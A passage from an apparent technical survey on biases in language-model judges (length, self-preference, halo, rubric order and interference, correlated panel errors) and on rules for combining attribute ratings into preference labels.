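| B is worse and the judge is strongly biased | −1 | +2 | +1 |

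More verdicts on this pair would measure the 73% more precisely without favouring any row. Adding other responses doesn't help either, because each has its own unknown quality, which can offset the change in γ. We can observe only the sum θ + γx, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality. Separate ratings have the same problem, since each rating always combines the true quality t(A,k) with the bonus γ(k)x(A).

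Slot bias doesn't have this problem, because swapping the order of the responses changes their slots but not their quality or length. Length can't be varied on its own in this way, because changing a response's length also changes the response.

Xu and colleagues checked the result on verdicts from four open-weight judges. They set γ to a range of values, refitted all the other parameters each time and recorded the log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well a model fits the data. If the verdicts held information about γ, some values would fit better than others. Within each of the 48 sets of responses, the log-likelihood was the same to four decimal places for every value of γ they tried. The largest sets were no more informative about γ than the smallest, despite having 26 times as many comparisons.

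Software that fits this model still returns a value for γ, because it includes a prior, meaning an assumption about which parameter values are plausible before any data arrive. If the prior on γ is weak, the estimate is approximately

estimated γ = Cov(θ + γx, x)/Var(x) = γ + Cov(θ, x)/Var(x).

Cov is the covariance across responses and Var is the variance. The first expression is the slope of apparent quality on length, so the method treats the whole association between them as bias. The second is the error in that estimate, which equals the slope of true quality on length. The estimate is right when true quality is uncorrelated with length. If better responses tend to be longer, the correction removes real quality along with the bias.

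Experiments by Xu and colleagues support this. They built answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some of them, regardless of quality. They then measured what share of the five best answers each judge's verdicts recovered. For five inexpensive judges, the correction raised this share from .50–.80 to .76–1.00. The gain was statistically significant for the two judges that had ten sets of answers, and the other three had too few sets for a meaningful test.

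On human-rated news summaries, where longer ones tended to be better, the same correction lowered the share from .52 to .43. On Nectar, a dataset whose reference rankings come from GPT-4, it lowered the share from .58 to .52. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 also ranks detailed responses higher, so its rankings may contain the same bias. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and the feature passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

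### Trusted anchors and paired versions

Correcting for length therefore requires information beyond the ordinary verdicts. One source is a small set of trusted anchors, which are pairs that people or a stronger judge have already labelled. Xu and colleagues fit the model with and without the correction, and apply the correction only if the corrected model agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one.

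They tested this rule by drawing anchors repeatedly and making 6,000 decisions for each number of anchors. With five anchors, the rule wrongly applied the correction twice. With ten or more it never did, but the decisions reused 60 sets of responses, so the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The rule also missed many useful corrections. Where elaboration was unrelated to quality, it applied the correction 22% of the time with five anchors and 59% with 40. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about ten times as much as the inexpensive judge's whole evaluation of a set, though developers can spread that cost if they reuse the set.

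Anchors show whether a correction brings the results closer to the anchor labels, but they don't measure γ. The labels must therefore be free of the preference that the developer wants to remove. If the stronger judge also favors elaborate answers, its labels will make a needed correction look harmful.

The other remedy is a paired design, which does measure γ. The researcher writes a terse and an elaborate version of the same answer and assumes that they are equally good. When the judge compares them, the two θ terms cancel:

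log-odds(elaborate preferred) = γ[x(elaborate) − x(terse)] + κ.

The term κ applies when the elaborate version comes first and changes sign when the order is reversed, so averaging the log-odds from the two orders leaves only γ.

With paired versions, the log-likelihood went from flat to sharply curved in γ. Within one unit on either side of the estimate, it varied by 10.8 with eight base answers and by 172.7 with 40. Even the smaller figure means that the best value of γ made the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst one in that range. Xu and colleagues could learn nothing about γ from the same verdicts when each version had its own θ. Pairing adds the assumption that the two versions are equally good, which is credible here because the researchers wrote the elaboration to be empty.

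In the example, we could test this by cutting B to 200 words while keeping every claim and every mistake. If its correctness rating falls from 4 to 3, the extra point came from length. Completeness would be harder to test, because cutting words may also remove something useful. A paired test also covers only the feature the researcher changed. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version in every equal-content pair that Xu and colleagues tried, yet it penalised obvious filler.

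### Changes to the rubric that affect responses differently

A judge uses the same rubric for both responses, so a cosmetic change to the rubric looks like a shared bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested one such change, the order in which the rubric lists its score options. Six open-weight judges rated responses on a five-point rubric with the scores listed in ten orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice.

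A judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B instead favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

The researchers then ranked four responses to each prompt by their average ratings, once from the ten different orders and once from ten repeats of the usual 1-to-5 order. The top-ranked response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. A leaning towards the last option has little effect on the rating of a response that clearly deserves a 4, but it can decide the rating of one on the border between 3 and 4. Because the same leaning affects the two ratings differently, subtraction leaves part of its effect in D.

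These percentages probably overstate the number of true reversals. At a temperature of 0, ten repeats of one order almost always give the same whole number, so responses often tie. Averaging over different orders breaks those ties and can change which response comes first. This may be why the top response changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no leaning towards any position.

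When judges rated several attributes in one prompt, moving an attribute to a different place in the list also shifted its average rating by up to 0.80 points. An equal shift for both responses could explain up to that whole amount and would cancel in D, so the figure doesn't measure the error in D.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on the scale, so that 1 meant excellent, then converted the ratings back. They also reran the original version to measure ordinary noise. Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its summary ratings on the rerun but only 80.8% after the reversal. Reversal caused more disagreement than a rerun in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than two percentage points in 30 of them.

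This design controls for noise, but it counts any changed rating as a disagreement, including equal changes to two responses' ratings, which would cancel in subtraction. The effect on rankings is more relevant to D. On BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with a separate rubric for each prompt, the direction of the scale changed which system scored best for two of the seven judges.

Averaging over versions of the rubric reduces both problems. Averaging over three orders of the score options gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, averaging over the two scale directions improved agreement in 13 of 14 combinations, usually by a small amount, but it requires rating everything twice.

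### Current evidence on length and self-preference

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the most reassuring evidence on length bias. They had 21 judges compare pairs of MT-Bench responses in both orders, then correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge and below 0.005 for 17 of them. They suggest that the bias has shrunk considerably since 2023, but don't claim that it is gone. They note that they used one set of instructions and suppressed the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering.

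The MT-Bench test would have caught a general tendency to pick the longer of two responses. It could not catch a length preference that offset a real weakness in the longer responses, because verdicts reflect both quality and bias. GPT-4o-mini's results varied greatly with the test design. It chose the elaborate version every time when the content was equal, but its correlation here was only 0.010, the highest of the 21. A word count may also miss a preference for answers that merely look substantial.

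A judge that relies on the appearance of responses can still look accurate on public benchmarks, because appearance alone predicts many of the labels. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on only the surface form of the responses. These predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes.

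Controlling for length can introduce the opposite problem by raising the scores of judges biased towards short answers. RewardBench required some preferred responses to be no longer than the rejected ones, and as a result the shorter response is correct in 59.7% of pairs.

A judge who notices very little can also get a low bias score. If a judge gives every response a 4, every D is zero and there is no length bias. A length test measures only whether a judge ignores differences that shouldn't matter, not whether it responds to those that should. Chen and colleagues tested both behaviours by editing scientific claims, with people deciding which edits should change the verdict. At settings where seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't change it, they changed it after only 31.9% of those that should.

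Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found neither a length preference nor self-preference in exam grading. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. These six combinations of model and effort level also graded all the answers against rubrics, most of which included an official answer.

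Within a question, longer answers got higher scores, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But although Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's overall, the two models' average scores differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded answers for covering more of the rubric, and that covering more also made the answers longer.

That explanation is plausible, but equal averages don't prove it. The averages would also be equal if Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the judges gave them a small bonus for length. No human examiner marked the answers, so the data can't rule this out. A large bonus for length would have produced a visible gap, since the number of characters more than doubled, unless a difference in quality happened to offset it.

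The evidence on self-preference is stronger because two groups of judges scored the same answers. Luna judges scored Luna's answers 0.012 below Sonnet's, and Sonnet judges scored them 0.003 below. Subtracting the second gap from the first removes the real difference in quality and leaves the difference between the two groups' biases. If each group favoured its own model, the result would be positive, but it is −0.009. The subtraction would also remove any shared preference for longer answers, so it can't answer the question about length. With only one model from each family, Lin can't tell a preference for a family from a preference for a particular model.

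The official answers may explain much of this result. When Lin removed the rubric's criteria on 12 of the questions but kept any official answer, agreement between judges hardly changed (.880 to .888, where 1 means interchangeable judges). When he removed the official answers too, agreement fell to .628 and scores rose by 0.074. Judges who rate advice or creative writing have no official answer to check against, so the absence of bias in these exams may not extend to them.

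## Whether biases on different attributes offset one another

A judge's bias toward longer responses can affect several attributes at once. The resulting errors in the attribute differences may offset each other or add up in D, depending on their signs and the weights.

### The condition for cancellation

A bonus of γ(k) points per unit of a feature x, such as length, leaves an error of γ(k)[x(A) − x(B)] in the attribute difference. Multiplying each error by the attribute's weight and adding them up gives

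bias in D = [x(A) − x(B)] × Σ w(k)γ(k).

The first factor is zero only if the two responses match on x. For every other pair, the bias is zero only if Σ w(k)γ(k) = 0. With positive weights, this means the judge's total weighted penalty for the feature on some attributes must equal its total weighted reward for the feature on others.

In the example, B is 100 words longer than A. Suppose the judge, because of this length, raises B's completeness from 4 to 5 and lowers its conciseness from 3 to 2, when the extra words justify neither change. A second judge instead adds a point to each of B's correctness, completeness and clarity scores.

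| Attribute | True d(k) | Judge 1: length helps completeness, hurts conciseness | Judge 2: length helps correctness, completeness and clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Completeness | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Clarity | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Conciseness | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| D, equal weights | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| D, conciseness at half weight | +0.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

With equal weights, the first judge gets D right even though two of the four attribute differences are wrong. If conciseness counts half as much, the true lead is +0.5 but the judge produces a tie. The ratings are the same in both rows, so the developer's choice of weights determined how much the bias changed D. The second judge's errors all favour B, and B wins under either set of weights.

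A judge may respond to other features, such as headings or a confident tone, and each feature has its own sum. Weights that cancel the effect of length will usually not cancel the effect of tone. A developer could look for weights that cancel several biases at once, but would have to measure γ(k) for every feature and attribute, for instance with paired versions. The weights would also no longer reflect how much each attribute matters.

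Offsetting also requires at least one attribute on which the feature lowers the response's score. The "goodness" score in *HelpSteer2* left out verbosity. If the model that supplied the ratings gave longer responses an extra 0.2 points on each of the score's three attributes, whose weights total 1.9, goodness would rise by 0.38, with no other term to offset the increase.

Including conciseness helps only if the judge notices wordiness. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels for six criteria, including response length. The judge detected 70% of the labeled cases of brevity but only 14% of the labeled cases of verbosity. Such a judge would rarely deduct the conciseness points that are supposed to offset a bonus on another attribute.

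Some rubrics also contain penalties, which are criteria with negative weights, such as "makes an unsupported claim". A penalty can offset one kind of bias. If length makes the judge more likely to answer yes to every criterion, γ(k) is positive for both rewards and penalties, and weights of +1 and −1 cancel the two errors. But if length makes the judge think better of the response, the judge will be more likely to grant the reward and less likely to apply the penalty. γ(k) is then positive for the reward and negative for the penalty, so both weighted errors favour the long response.

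### Random errors that rise and fall together

Judges also make errors that no feature of the response predicts. Adding the scores for several attributes can average out these errors, to the extent that they are independent across attributes.

Suppose there are K attributes with equal weights, the error on each has variance σ², and the errors on any two attributes have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average error:

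σ² × (1 + (K − 1)r)/K = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/K].

In the second form, adding attributes shrinks (1 − r)/K towards zero but does not change r, which limits how much averaging can reduce the variance. If r is .264, averaging five attributes reduces the variance to 41% of one attribute's, averaging twenty reduces it to 30%, and no number of attributes brings it below 26.4%.

| Correlation between errors (r), five attributes | Variance of the average error, relative to one attribute | Standard deviation, relative to one attribute | Equivalent number of independent attributes |
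|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| .264 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 2.4 |
| .93 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.1 |

The .264 comes from Sunkavalli's essay audit. The .93 comes from correlations between ratings on a chatbot benchmark and probably overstates the correlation between errors.

These correlations matter for close pairs. In the earlier example with noisy ratings, B wins about 24% of the time if the errors are independent, 30% if the errors within each response correlate at .264, and 36% if they correlate at .93.

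The formula also covers errors that offset each other, which have a negative r. With five attributes, the errors would cancel completely at r = −.25, where underratings on other attributes add up to the same amount as each overrating. A judge's general impression of a response raises r.

### General impressions of one response and of both

Psychologists have documented halo in human ratings since Thorndike (1920). Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite that work as one reason to have language models judge each criterion separately. Halo affects D differently depending on whether the general impression covers both responses or only one.

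Split the judge's error on attribute k of response A into three parts:

e(A,k) = m + h(A) + n(A,k).

Here m is a general impression that applies equally to both responses, h(A) is an impression of A alone, and n(A,k) is a separate error on each attribute. Subtracting B's error removes m. The impressions h(A) and h(B) remain in every attribute difference, so summing gives

halo in D = [h(A) − h(B)] × Σ w(k).

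Suppose the judge finds the topic interesting and adds a point to the completeness and clarity of both responses. The attribute differences stay at (+1, −1, 0, +1), and D stays at +1. If the judge instead admires A's opening and adds half a point to all four of A's ratings, each attribute difference is off by half a point, but D rises from +1 to +3. If the judge had admired B's opening and raised B's ratings by the same amount, D would have been −1. No set of positive weights cancels this error.

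If the better response also makes the better impression, halo exaggerates the size of D but leaves its sign correct. The sign can be wrong when the impression comes from something other than quality, such as polished formatting.

Subtraction can also lower the correlation between errors on different attributes. Let M, H and N be the variances of the three parts in the same split. The errors on two attributes of one response correlate at (M + H)/(M + H + N), and the errors in two attribute differences correlate at H/(H + N). If the correlation before subtraction is .264, it falls to zero when the whole impression was common to both responses, falls to .15 when half the impression's variance was common, and stays at .264 when the impression was specific to each response.

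### Why correlated ratings do not prove halo

On language-model benchmarks, ratings of different attributes are often almost perfectly correlated. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Four language-model judges compared responses with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation was above .93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully tell the criteria apart.

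These scores already compare a response with a baseline, so an impression that affected both responses equally should have cancelled out. The rest is a mixture of halo effect and real quality.

The two sources combine in a simple way if the errors are unrelated to quality. Let R be the share of the variance in each rating that comes from true quality, and let ρ be the correlation between the true qualities on two attributes. Then

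observed correlation = Rρ + (1 − R)r.

If R is .95 and the true qualities correlate at ρ = .98, the ratings correlate at .93 even though the errors are independent. If R is only .80, true quality can contribute at most .80 to the ratings' correlation, and the errors must correlate at .65 or more for the ratings to correlate at .93. Without knowing R and ρ, we can't tell how much of the .93 is halo, so the last row of the table above illustrates a severe case and doesn't estimate the halo in Arena-Hard Auto.

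Correlations above .93 also occur in human ratings, not just those of language models. Rao and Callison-Burch report that correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at .94 in the labels of *HelpSteer2*. This doesn't show that such correlations are harmless, because the annotators' general impression of a response may have influenced their ratings too.

Correlations are lower on some other rubrics. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of .45 to .74 among five criteria over 210 attempts at consulting tasks, with a mean of about .60. According to the paper, the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities, so a total that treats the five criteria as separate overstates how much distinct information it contains. Each criterion still affected some decisions about whether to accept an attempt, so a high correlation alone is not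 a reason to drop one.

Longer answers tend to be more complete but less concise, so real quality on completeness and conciseness should often diverge. A very high correlation between ratings of those two attributes would therefore be better evidence of a halo effect than a very high correlation between ratings of correctness and helpfulness.

Another approach is to deliberately remove the real correlation between attributes. For their response-length test, Rao and Callison-Burch built conversations that include factually wrong but naturally written answers. A judge who relies on one overall impression must misrate their accuracy, their naturalness, or both.

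Internal consistency, which many people use as a sign of reliability, doesn't help here because halo raises it. For five attributes with an average correlation of .60, Cronbach's alpha, the standard coefficient, is .88. If the average correlation is .93, alpha rises to .99. A judge who rates every attribute from one overall opinion would therefore get a higher alpha than a judge who weighs each attribute separately.

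### Halo in the essay audit

Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model to predict each score, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score to get a residual. If a judge's residuals on the five competencies still rise and fall together from essay to essay, one impression is affecting several of the judge's scores.

The judges' scores on different competencies correlated at .48 to .79 before this adjustment. The residuals correlated at .15 to .49, with a mean of .264 across the twelve judges, so real quality accounts for much of the raw correlation.

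Subtracting one essay's scores from another's would leave nearly all of this halo in place, because the residual correlations mostly reflect judges' impressions of individual essays. The model has already removed each judge's general severity, the largest impression common to all essays. A judge could still be generous to every essay on one prompt, but the judge-by-prompt variance in the audit was small.

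They may also understate halo. The model estimates an essay's quality from the whole panel's scores, so an impression that most judges share counts as quality. The .264 covers only the halo that remains after this.

The accuracy of a judge's totals does not show how much halo it has. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the most halo, at .49, yet its average severity was only 23 points and its typical error of 165 points tied with that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick for the lowest in the panel. Llama 4 Maverick had a halo of .16. If both judges made equally large errors on single competencies, averaging over five competencies would reduce the error variance to 0.59 times that of one competency for Nova 2 Lite and 0.33 times for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick's totals were no more accurate, so it presumably made larger errors of other kinds, such as its harsher average severity of 40 points.

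We don't yet know whether language models show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned analysis compared the model judges' scores on Portuguese essays with trained human raters' scores on two English essay tasks. Human halo was close to zero on one task (.00 to .07) and .26 on the other. The judges' mean halo exceeded the pooled human value of .148 by slightly more than the .10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the human raters and the judges scored different essays, in different languages, using different scoring categories.

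Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the same traits the people had scored, and included both groups in one model for each task.

| Essay task | Judges' halo, range (median) | The two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| First | .07–.36 (.19) | .36 and .47 |
| Second | .27–.58 (.37) | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the person with more halo on either task, so the excess that the planned comparison seemed to show disappeared. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the comparison with a plan fixed in advance.

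The people's halo also depended on who else was in the model. The same scores gave a halo of .00 to .26 when the model contained only people, and .36 to .59 when it included the judges too. This is probably because, with only two raters, an impression they share becomes part of the essay's estimated quality. Adding eleven judges shifts that estimate towards the judges' view, so what the two people have in common then appears in their residuals. Halo figures from studies with different panels or rubrics are therefore not comparable, and .264 is only a rough guide to r for other judges.

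### When a verdict depends on the other criteria in the prompt

Many developers save time by asking for all the ratings in one call. If the judge writes its ratings one after another, the earlier ones are in its context when it produces the later ones. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls the result rubric interference, meaning that the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt.

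The test compares the judge's verdicts on each criterion when it sees that criterion alone and when it sees the whole set. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested.

| Dataset | Scale | Verdicts that stayed the same | Responses with no changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Yes or no | 88.7% | 36% |
| ResearchQA (scientific questions) | 0 to 4 | 72.0% | 25% |
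| FLASK (general instructions) | 1 to 5 | 70.1% | 41% |

Random variation explains little of this, since repeated runs with different seeds agreed on at least 98% of verdicts. The changes also grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B's average change was 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations, which a judge should ignore, changed at least one of the original verdicts on 80% of responses.

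Interference can make errors offset each other as well as compound. In one FLASK case, Qwen3-14B judged an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. It gave comprehension and factuality a 3 each when it scored them separately, but gave comprehension a 4 and factuality a 2 when it scored them together. With equal weights, the two changes cancel, so they can't be seen in the total.

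A rough check suggests that the changes cluster somewhat in particular responses. FLASK has three criteria for every response, so if 29.9% of verdicts changed independently, about 34% of responses would have no change. The actual figure was 41%. The effect on D depends on whether the changes within a response usually went in the same direction, which this check doesn't show.

These figures also describe one response at a time. If seeing the other criteria lowers the factuality rating by a point for both A and B, subtraction removes the shift. The shift is less likely to be equal for both if it depends on what the judge has just written about each response, as in the FLASK case. Attention patterns in ten ResearchQA samples suggest such a dependence. While Qwen3-14B wrote its analysis of the second criterion, about 17% of its attention within the output went to its analysis of the first.

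### Scoring each attribute in its own call

The obvious remedy is to ask about one attribute at a time, so that no rating can influence the next. Sunkavalli tried this in an exploratory test with the six least expensive judges, using 3,750 extra calls. The median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved.

For five attributes, the formula gives an average error whose variance is 0.45 times that of a single attribute's error with the first value and 0.33 times with the second, a reduction of about 27%. This assumes that separate calls don't change the size of the errors on single attributes. Some halo remains because the judge still reads the whole essay in each call and can form the same general impression every time.

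The case for separate calls is weaker when the measure is accuracy on single criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch compared separate calls with whole-rubric judging, using three current models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and nine sets of human judgments from seven benchmarks. Whole-rubric judging was more accurate in 13 of the 27 combinations of judge and set, equally accurate in 3 and less accurate in 11.

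Only two differences remained significant in the main test after a correction for the number of comparisons, and both favoured whole-rubric judging. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, Luna gained 5.9 percentage points and Gemini 6.1. Luna lost 5.3 points on LFQA, a set of long answers to questions from the public, but this loss was significant in a second test and not in the main one.

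The ELLIPSE gains may not carry over to signed differences. Luna rated the essays 1.28 levels below the human labels with separate calls and 1.05 levels below with the whole rubric. Gemini's gap fell from 0.77 to 0.67, while DeepSeek became slightly harsher and did not gain. A judge that becomes less harsh will match more labels exactly even if it compares essays no better, and subtracting one essay's rating from another's would have removed the constant part of that harshness anyway.

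The method affects the verdicts. Luna's verdicts differed between the two methods on 24.3% of response–criterion pairs, Gemini's on 11.6% and DeepSeek's on 22.6%. Rerunning the whole-rubric prompt on a sample changed 13.8% of Luna's verdicts, 7.4% of Gemini's and 12.1% of DeepSeek's. On that sample, switching methods changed more verdicts than rerunning the prompt did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The two methods were run eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could explain part of the difference.

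Sunkavalli measured something different from Rao and Callison-Burch, and their results are compatible. Separate calls can make the errors in the ratings less alike without making the rating on any single criterion much more accurate, and that would improve D. A direct test would compare D from both methods with human preferences between the same pairs of responses.

Feuer and colleagues come closer to such a test. When they scored the five criteria one at a time, the raw scores changed substantially but the ranking of models did not. This would happen if the shifts affected every model's responses equally, because equal shifts cancel when models are compared. They conclude that scoring the criteria together did not cause the problems they found. But a stable ranking alone doesn't show that the correlations between criteria stayed high.

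A judge can get a criterion wrong even when it judges that criterion alone. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports how often the verdicts on HealthBench matched those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

| Judge | Each criterion alone | All criteria together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .702 | .726 |
| Qwen3-8B | .729 | .773 |
| Qwen3-14B | .801 | .795 |
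| Qwen3-32B | .830 | .815 |

The two smallest judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they saw the criteria together. As the paper acknowledges, related criteria may give a weak judge useful context. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy.

The paper's remedy is to train the judge to give the same verdicts in one call as in separate calls, which helps only if the separate verdicts are good. On ResearchQA, this training raised Qwen3-14B's agreement between the two methods from .768 to .900. But similar training on HealthBench lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 from .773 to .731 when Qwen3-8B scored the criteria together.

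In the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. Most of the cost comes from the judge's reasoning and explanations, which it writes for every criterion with either method.

### The same formula for a panel of judges

Errors can also be correlated across judges, and the same formula then limits what a panel can average out. Its reciprocal gives the number of independent judges to which a panel of K judges is equivalent:

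K / (1 + (K − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had answers from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of .391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five are equivalent to 1.96, and a panel of any size would stay below about 2.6.

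The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

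Kohli tried more elaborate ways of combining the votes, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one, even when they could use the correct answers.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers. A third of the items were drawn from those on which people disagreed most, and judges who agree on a reasonable minority answer are all counted as wrong. But Kohli also tested the panel on preferences between two responses from RewardBench, and there the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. The judges' errors therefore remain correlated when they compare responses, which is what matters for D.

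Rao and Callison-Burch found that even judges of different designs share errors. They compared the three language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. On the 84 verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, twelve from each of seven sets of human ratings, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. Independent errors would have produced about 50%, even allowing for judges who are harsh on the same criterion. People had often disagreed about these cases, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable.

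Adding judges reduces halo peculiar to one judge more effectively than adding attributes does. Suppose a developer collects fifteen ratings of each response, and each judge's errors on different attributes correlate at .264. If one judge rates fifteen attributes, the average error has 31% of a single rating's variance. If three judges rate five attributes each, it has 14% if their errors are independent, and about 24% if their average errors correlate at Kohli's .391. The 24% figure is only a rough guide, since Kohli's correlation comes from a different task. Neither design would remove an impression that all three judges share.

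## From attribute differences to one preference label

A developer still needs a rule for turning the attribute differences into a preference label. The weighted sum D is the usual choice, but two simpler rules can give different labels from the same ratings, and each rule is vulnerable to different biases.

### Three rules for combining differences

With the weighted sum, the label is the sign of D. With a majority of signs, the preferred response is the one that leads on more attributes, regardless of the size of the leads. Under dominance, A is preferred only if it is no worse than B on every attribute and better on at least one.

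Suppose A is slightly more correct and complete than B, equally clear, but much wordier, so the attribute differences are (+1, +1, 0, −3). With equal weights, D is −1 and B wins. A wins under the majority rule, because it leads on two attributes and B leads on one. Dominance yields no preference, because each response is better on at least one attribute.

With equal weights, the sum and the majority can give different labels only when some leads are larger than others. On a yes-or-no rubric, every difference is −1, 0 or +1, so D is the number of A's leads minus the number of B's, and the two rules always give the same label.

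The next table applies all three rules to the example from the start, with equal weights and several judge errors.

| Ratings | Attribute differences | Weighted sum | Majority | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratings | (+1, −1, 0, +1) | A by 1 | A, 2 to 1 | No verdict |
| Judge misreads A and takes two points off its completeness | (+1, −3, 0, +1) | B by 1 | A, 2 to 1 | No verdict |
| Judge likes length and adds a point to B's completeness and clarity | (+1, −2, −1, +1) | B by 1 | Tie, 2 to 2 | No verdict |
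| Judge is impressed by A and adds a point to its completeness and clarity | (+1, 0, +1, +1) | A by 3 | A, 3 to 0 | A |

The majority rule limits a large error on one attribute to a single vote, but it does the same to a large true difference. It protects less against a bias that affects several attributes. When one response dominates, any positive weights would pick it as the winner, but a halo effect can create dominance. If the signs of four attribute differences were independent and never zero, one response would dominate in 12.5% of pairs. A judge who copied one overall impression into every rating would produce dominance in every pair.

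Majorities can also form a cycle. Suppose three attributes rank three responses in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two attributes to one. Weighted sums can't produce a cycle, because D is the difference between two totals and totals always have an order. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't reproduce one either.

Dominance is most useful for narrowing a choice before anyone has agreed on weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how two researchers helped the Denver police choose a new bullet by asking ballistics experts to rate the candidates. Only eight bullets were not dominated by another on stopping effectiveness and risk of harm, so any weighting of the two would have led to one of those eight.

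### Equal or fitted weights

A developer who uses the weighted sum can set the weights equal, fit them to trusted labels, or ask a language model for them. Dawes's classic defence of equal weights reviews studies that predicted an outcome, such as a student's grades, from several measures. The table below gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for equal weights and for regression weights, which are fitted to earlier cases.

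| Outcome | Cases per measure | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 78 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students | 9 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 37 (about 18 in the half used for fitting) | .48 | .38 |

Regression won only where it had the most data. This fits Dawes's rule of thumb that regression weights need 15 to 20 cases per measure before they beat equal weights on new cases. For four attributes, that would be 60 to 80 trusted labels. The real number is probably higher, because a label records only which response won, which is less information than a grade holds.

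Equal weights do well partly because moderate changes in the weights barely change the totals. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at .80. But two totals can correlate highly and still produce different labels. If the attribute differences are normally distributed around zero, we can calculate how often these two weightings would produce different winners.

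| Correlation between the two attribute differences | Correlation between the two totals | Pairs with different winners |
|---|---|---|
| .93 | .99 | 4% |
| 0 | .80 | 20% |
| −.5 | .50 | 33% |

When attribute ratings correlate as strongly as they do on Arena-Hard Auto, the weights hardly matter, whether the correlation comes from real quality or a halo effect. The weights matter most when attributes conflict, as completeness and conciseness often do. Dawes claims robustness to the choice of weights only for measures that don't correlate negatively.

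Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, claimed to prove that replacing regression weights with equal weights loses almost no accuracy under very general conditions. Pruzek and Frederick replied in 1978 that equal weights help only in very limited situations. de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, explain the dispute as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are usually somewhat wrong, but they don't change from sample to sample because they aren't estimated from the data. Regression weights are right on average but vary from sample to sample, especially when samples are small.

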